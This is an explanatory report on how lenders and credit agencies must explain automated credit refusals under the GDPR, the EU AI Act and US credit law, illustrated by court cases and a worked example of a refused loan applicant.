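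An applicant often needs to know whether to correct a record, change something or appeal. Testing whether an explanation helps with this would mean giving different explanations to real applicants at random and following them for months, which none of these experiments did. Such a test would count how many applicants found a mistake in the bureau's entry, how many won an appeal, and how many spent a year improving something that made no difference to the score.

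## Practice and law: who is given an explanation, and of what

An applicant who is refused credit learns only what the lender or the agency that scored them decides to send. That depends partly on how organisations use explanation methods and partly on what the law makes them disclose.

### Explanations for engineers

The best-known evidence about how explanations are used comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), a study led by Umang Bhatt that predates today's chat assistants. It draws on two sets of interviews. For one set, Fiddler Labs, which makes software for monitoring models, held about twenty interviews with technology and finance teams that did not yet use explanation methods, to find out what they hoped to gain. The main set covered roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations. About a third of these people worked for non-profits such as universities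 and think tanks, and the rest worked for companies.

Most of the explanations in use went to the organisations' own machine-learning engineers, who wanted to find faults in their models, and few were meant for the people the models affected. Thirty interviews cannot show how common this was across industry, but there is good reason to expect it. An engineer who doubts a heatmap can discard it, or change the model and run it again, while an applicant has only the letter and no way to test what it says.

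*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a day-long workshop that brought together academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers because these groups had hardly discussed explainability with one another.

There is little evidence that this has changed since. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi et al., 2026) argues that the people who oversee language models still cannot use most auditing tools. The tools require programming, and some send the data under test to outside companies, which can be unlawful for medical or legal records. Compliance officers and specialists in the model's subject therefore depend on engineers to check the model. The paper compares tools but does not survey users, and it introduces its own tool. That tool displays, among other things, the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote,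 which may help an examiner find doubtful passages but does not show how the model produced them.

The newer evidence about what decision subjects are told comes from disputes over credit scores. One Austrian agency told a customer that it made no automated decisions, and a court disagreed, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*. In Germany, a bank turned down a loan applicant to whom the credit agency SCHUFA had given a score of 85.96%. A court in Wiesbaden found in late 2025 that SCHUFA had not explained which factors produced that score, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. These cases show that large agencies were still sending very general replies, but they are weak evidence of what the average reply contains, because people who receive a satisfactory answer rarely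 sue.

### The European right to the logic of a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but a person subject to such a decision can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to find out whether such a decision exists, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to learn its consequences.

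For years, scholars disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, trace the idea to Goodman and Flaxman, who derived such a right from several of the regulation's articles, read together. The regulation explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, which is not binding. Edwards and Veale warned that the right might be an illusion, because a company could keep making poor decisions as long as it attached explanations that nobody could use to challenge them. By contrast, according to the research programme AlgoSoc, Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's highest court, read Article 15(1)(h) as covering both the method of calculation and the reasons for a certain result.

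The Court of Justice settled the main point in February 2025, in the case of a customer known as CK. An Austrian phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK was puzzled because the score was good. The agency explained only that it had used certain social and demographic data and given them equal weight, according to extracts from the judgment on datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal website.

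An Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The court in Vienna that had to enforce the ruling did not know what the agency was required to disclose to CK. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least the data and the formula behind the score. It also wanted CK, who had been refused despite a good score, to be able to check whether the logic the agency disclosed had produced the profile.

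### Neither the formula nor every step

The agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

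The judges rejected two easier ways to comply, which Bristows' *Giving away the secret sauce*, a law firm's commentary, quotes as "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" and a "detailed description of all the steps". Neither is enough, because the customer needs something concise and intelligible. The judges reasoned that a person who wants to contest a decision has to know what to contest, and a page of equations does not help with that. They added that the company must explain even a complicated process.

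A letter listing the small loan network's nine parameters or its fourteen operations would break the rule. The bank could probably satisfy the Court by writing that it checks files whose records disagree, and that it would have passed this file if the applicant had declared the default that the bureau lists.

Of Zednik's four questions, the Court mainly asks "why", meaning which facts about the person contributed to the result. The example about different data concerns only inputs and outputs, although the phrase "how they have been used" sounds like a demand for the internal steps. A company can answer truthfully by rerunning its model with one item of data changed, provided it still has the version that made the decision.

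The word "actually" sets a standard that some explanation methods cannot meet. A surrogate model's formula describes a procedure that the company did not apply, so the company would have to confirm the formula's effects on the original model, and could then report those effects instead of the formula. A lender that sent the applicant a language model's reasoning trace would also not meet the standard if the trace omitted the consideration that changed the answer.

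National authorities have asked for explanations of individual cases. Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that each reply had to address the person's case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to comply. The Wiesbaden court applied the same standard to SCHUFA and let the regional data protection authority choose how to enforce it, according to a summary by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce.

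Another German court went further in 2025 and required an explanation of which data affected a score, in what way and with what weight. This is a reasonable request for a score that adds up points, where it has an exact answer, but it may have no answer for a neural network. In the loan network, a default on record at the bureau raises the output by 1 if the applicant declared no default, and lowers it by 1 if the applicant declared one. The bureau's record therefore has no single weight, and a lender who gave one to comply with the court would be making a false statement.

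SCHUFA has since changed its score. According to PwC Legal, the 2026 version uses only 12 factors, such as the age of the oldest credit card and the number of recent credit enquiries, and the company named explainability as one of its aims. A list of factors does not show how they combine, but a model this small can have a complete and readable description. Using such a model is an alternative to post hoc explanation. It isn't possible for translating poems, but it seems quite feasible for credit scoring.

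### Trade secrets and other ways out

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information on such grounds has to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion.

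An examiner may therefore see the whole formula while the customer sees only a summary. This suits both roles fairly well, because the examiner can check that the summary matches the formula. The authority must have the staff and tools to do this, and the check is much harder when the system is a neural network.

Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* highlights a passage that recommends "simple ways" to convey the rationale or the criteria, and does not require disclosure of the full algorithm. The Court also requires a company to tell customers how it used their data, so a list of criteria alone would not be enough, although a company could read the passage as permitting one.

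Companies can also dispute that Article 22 applies. When a credit agency produces a score and a bank or phone company then makes the decision, each can say that it did not make an automated decision on its own. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court of Justice closed most of this gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA by treating automated credit scoring as a decision in itself. This applies when the lender relies heavily on the score, so someone has to show that it did. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 case in which a court in Bamberg inferred this reliance from the way SCHUFA sells its scores and from banks' letters. In another German case, the court found no automated decision, so the customer had no right to the scoring logic.

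Credit agencies often combine facts about a person with statistics about people of the same age or district. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also narrowed access by holding that such statistics are not personal data, even when an agency uses them to calculate someone's score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* stresses that the judgment concerned only the ordinary right to a copy of one's data and left open whether an agency must reveal the statistics as part of the logic behind a score. If it doesn't have to, a person could receive every item in their own file and still be unable to tell why living in one street lowers a score more than living in another.

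### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, with the strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop systems, from deployers, such as banks, who use them.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the accompanying instructions must cover, including the system's purpose, its accuracy and robustness, its risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies the few items that concern explaining an output. The Act requires these only "where applicable", so a provider whose system offers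 no explanations may have nothing to write under them.

These mostly answer "what" and "why" questions for people who operate a system or act on its output, and a provider can supply most of this information truthfully without knowing what the hidden units do. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, goes further and states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works. No current method could fully provide that understanding for a large neural network, and the binding article does not require it.

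Gyevnar and colleagues pointed out that many explanation tools are themselves AI systems, yet the draft AI Act gave no guidance on how to certify them. A provider could add a heatmap to its product and count this as transparency, although some heatmaps stay the same when the model's weights are scrambled.

Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated. If a bank employee reads the AI system's score and then refuses a loan, the bank may be able to avoid the GDPR's rules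 on automated decisions, but Article 86 still covers the refusal.

The article's wording requires less information about the processing than the Court of Justice did. A bank can state the role of the system truthfully in one sentence, for example that an employee refused every application with a risk value above 0.7. The "main elements of the decision" might mean only that the value was too high, in which case the right would add little to the refusal letter, or they might include the facts that made it high. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge a decision effectively. Such an explanation would have to include those facts.

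### Which dates apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 13 will apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

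It is harder to tell when Article 86 took effect. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and the exceptions listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, an up-to-date copy of the clause on dates, do not include Article 86. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in the chapter on market surveillance, and the amendment did not postpone that chapter. Formally, therefore, people have had this right for four months.

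The right to an explanation in Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Every credit model now in use would be exempt, perhaps for as long as the bank keeps the same design. A court could decide otherwise, since Article 86 simply refers to systems listed in Annex III. The exemption is more limited for public authorities, because they and their suppliers must bring even old systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

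### Specific reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before any of them used neural networks to make the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If it relied on a credit report, a separate law entitles the applicant to the name of the agency, the score and its key factors, a free copy of the report, and a chance to dispute errors.

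These rules require only a very short explanation of why a decision was made. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender may list "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short or how much this mattered. But the reasons must be the real ones, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that would look odd to the applicant.

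The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons for a points-based score. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, the applicant has 60 points and needs 105.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all |
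|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 38 | **20** | 18 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 10 | 22 | 34 | 12 | **24** |

A notice with room for two reasons would list credit history and income under the first method, and credit enquiries and income under the second. Both notices are lawful and accurate about the points, but they would lead the applicant to fix different things. The choice of comparison group changes the reasons given, just as the choice of baseline changes Shapley values, even though the model here is a simple sum that anyone can read.

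With a neural network, the lender must also find out what each factor contributed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that lenders could not excuse vague reasons by saying their algorithm was too complex to understand. Lenders who used post hoc explanation methods had to be able to confirm that the results were accurate. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on its sample form when the true reason was more specific.

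The Bureau can easily reverse such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars. Lenders can often meet this duty by changing inputs and running the model again. Copying the top four SHAP values without checking them is not enough, because a feature with a SHAP value of zero may have decided the outcome.

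### One refused applicant

Suppose someone applies for a loan in December 2026. The bank's neural network gives the application a risk value of 0.794, and a program refuses every application with a value above 0.7 without any employee looking at it. The applicant's file contains a default that the credit bureau listed by mistake. The bank still has the model and can test what would have happened with a different file.

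| Change to the file | Risk value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.794 | Refused |
| Default removed | 0.66 | Granted |
| Income €4,000 higher | 0.75 | Refused |
| Address in the next district | 0.69 | Granted |

In the EU, the applicant could use Article 15(1)(h) to find out which data the bank used and how they affected the result. This would reveal the default, and the applicant could then have it corrected and contest the refusal before a human being. The bank would also have to disclose that it used the address. It is less certain that the bank would have to disclose the last row of the table. The Court of Justice suggested describing how different data would have affected the result but did not specify which differences to report, so a bank could describe only the default and the income.

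Even after Article 13 takes effect, it would give the applicant nothing directly, because the instructions it requires are for the bank. If Article 86 already applies, the bank would have to explain that the network's value decided the matter. It would have to name the default or the address only if these count as main elements of the decision.

An American applicant would receive a notice with a reason such as "delinquent credit obligations", the name of the bureau, and instructions for disputing the entry. The applicant would not learn from it that removing the default would have been enough, but it might list the address as a reason. In these tests, removing the default lowers the value by 0.134, moving to the next district by 0.104, and the higher income by 0.044. If the lender selects its reasons by the size of these reductions and gives two, the address has to be one of them.

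| Rule | What the applicant could obtain | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The data used and how they affected the result; review by a person | The effect of changes the bank did not report; general statistics about the district |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Nothing directly | Everything in the instructions, unless the bank passes it on |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The part the system played; the main elements of the decision | Which facts raised the risk value, on a narrow reading |
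| US credit law | The principal reasons; the agency's score; a way to dispute its report | The size and direction of each effect |

The applicant would not learn under any of these rules how the network gets from an address to a higher risk. It might have learned that people in the district earn less, or it might treat the address as a sign of where residents' parents were born. Either could produce the same four risk values. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal states to find out which it does, and they might not succeed unless the model is small.

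The applicant also has to trust that the bank's table is accurate. Nobody outside the bank can rerun the model, so the applicant couldn't tell a mistaken or dishonest account from a true one. CK had the same problem with Dun & Bradstreet. In the EU, the remedy is to ask the data protection authority or a court to examine what the company withheld.

Most applicants would have no reason to go that far. Once the bureau removes the default, the risk value falls to 0.66 and the bank grants the loan. The applicant may never discover that the address alone could have decided the application, and the bank will keep using it for everyone else in the district.
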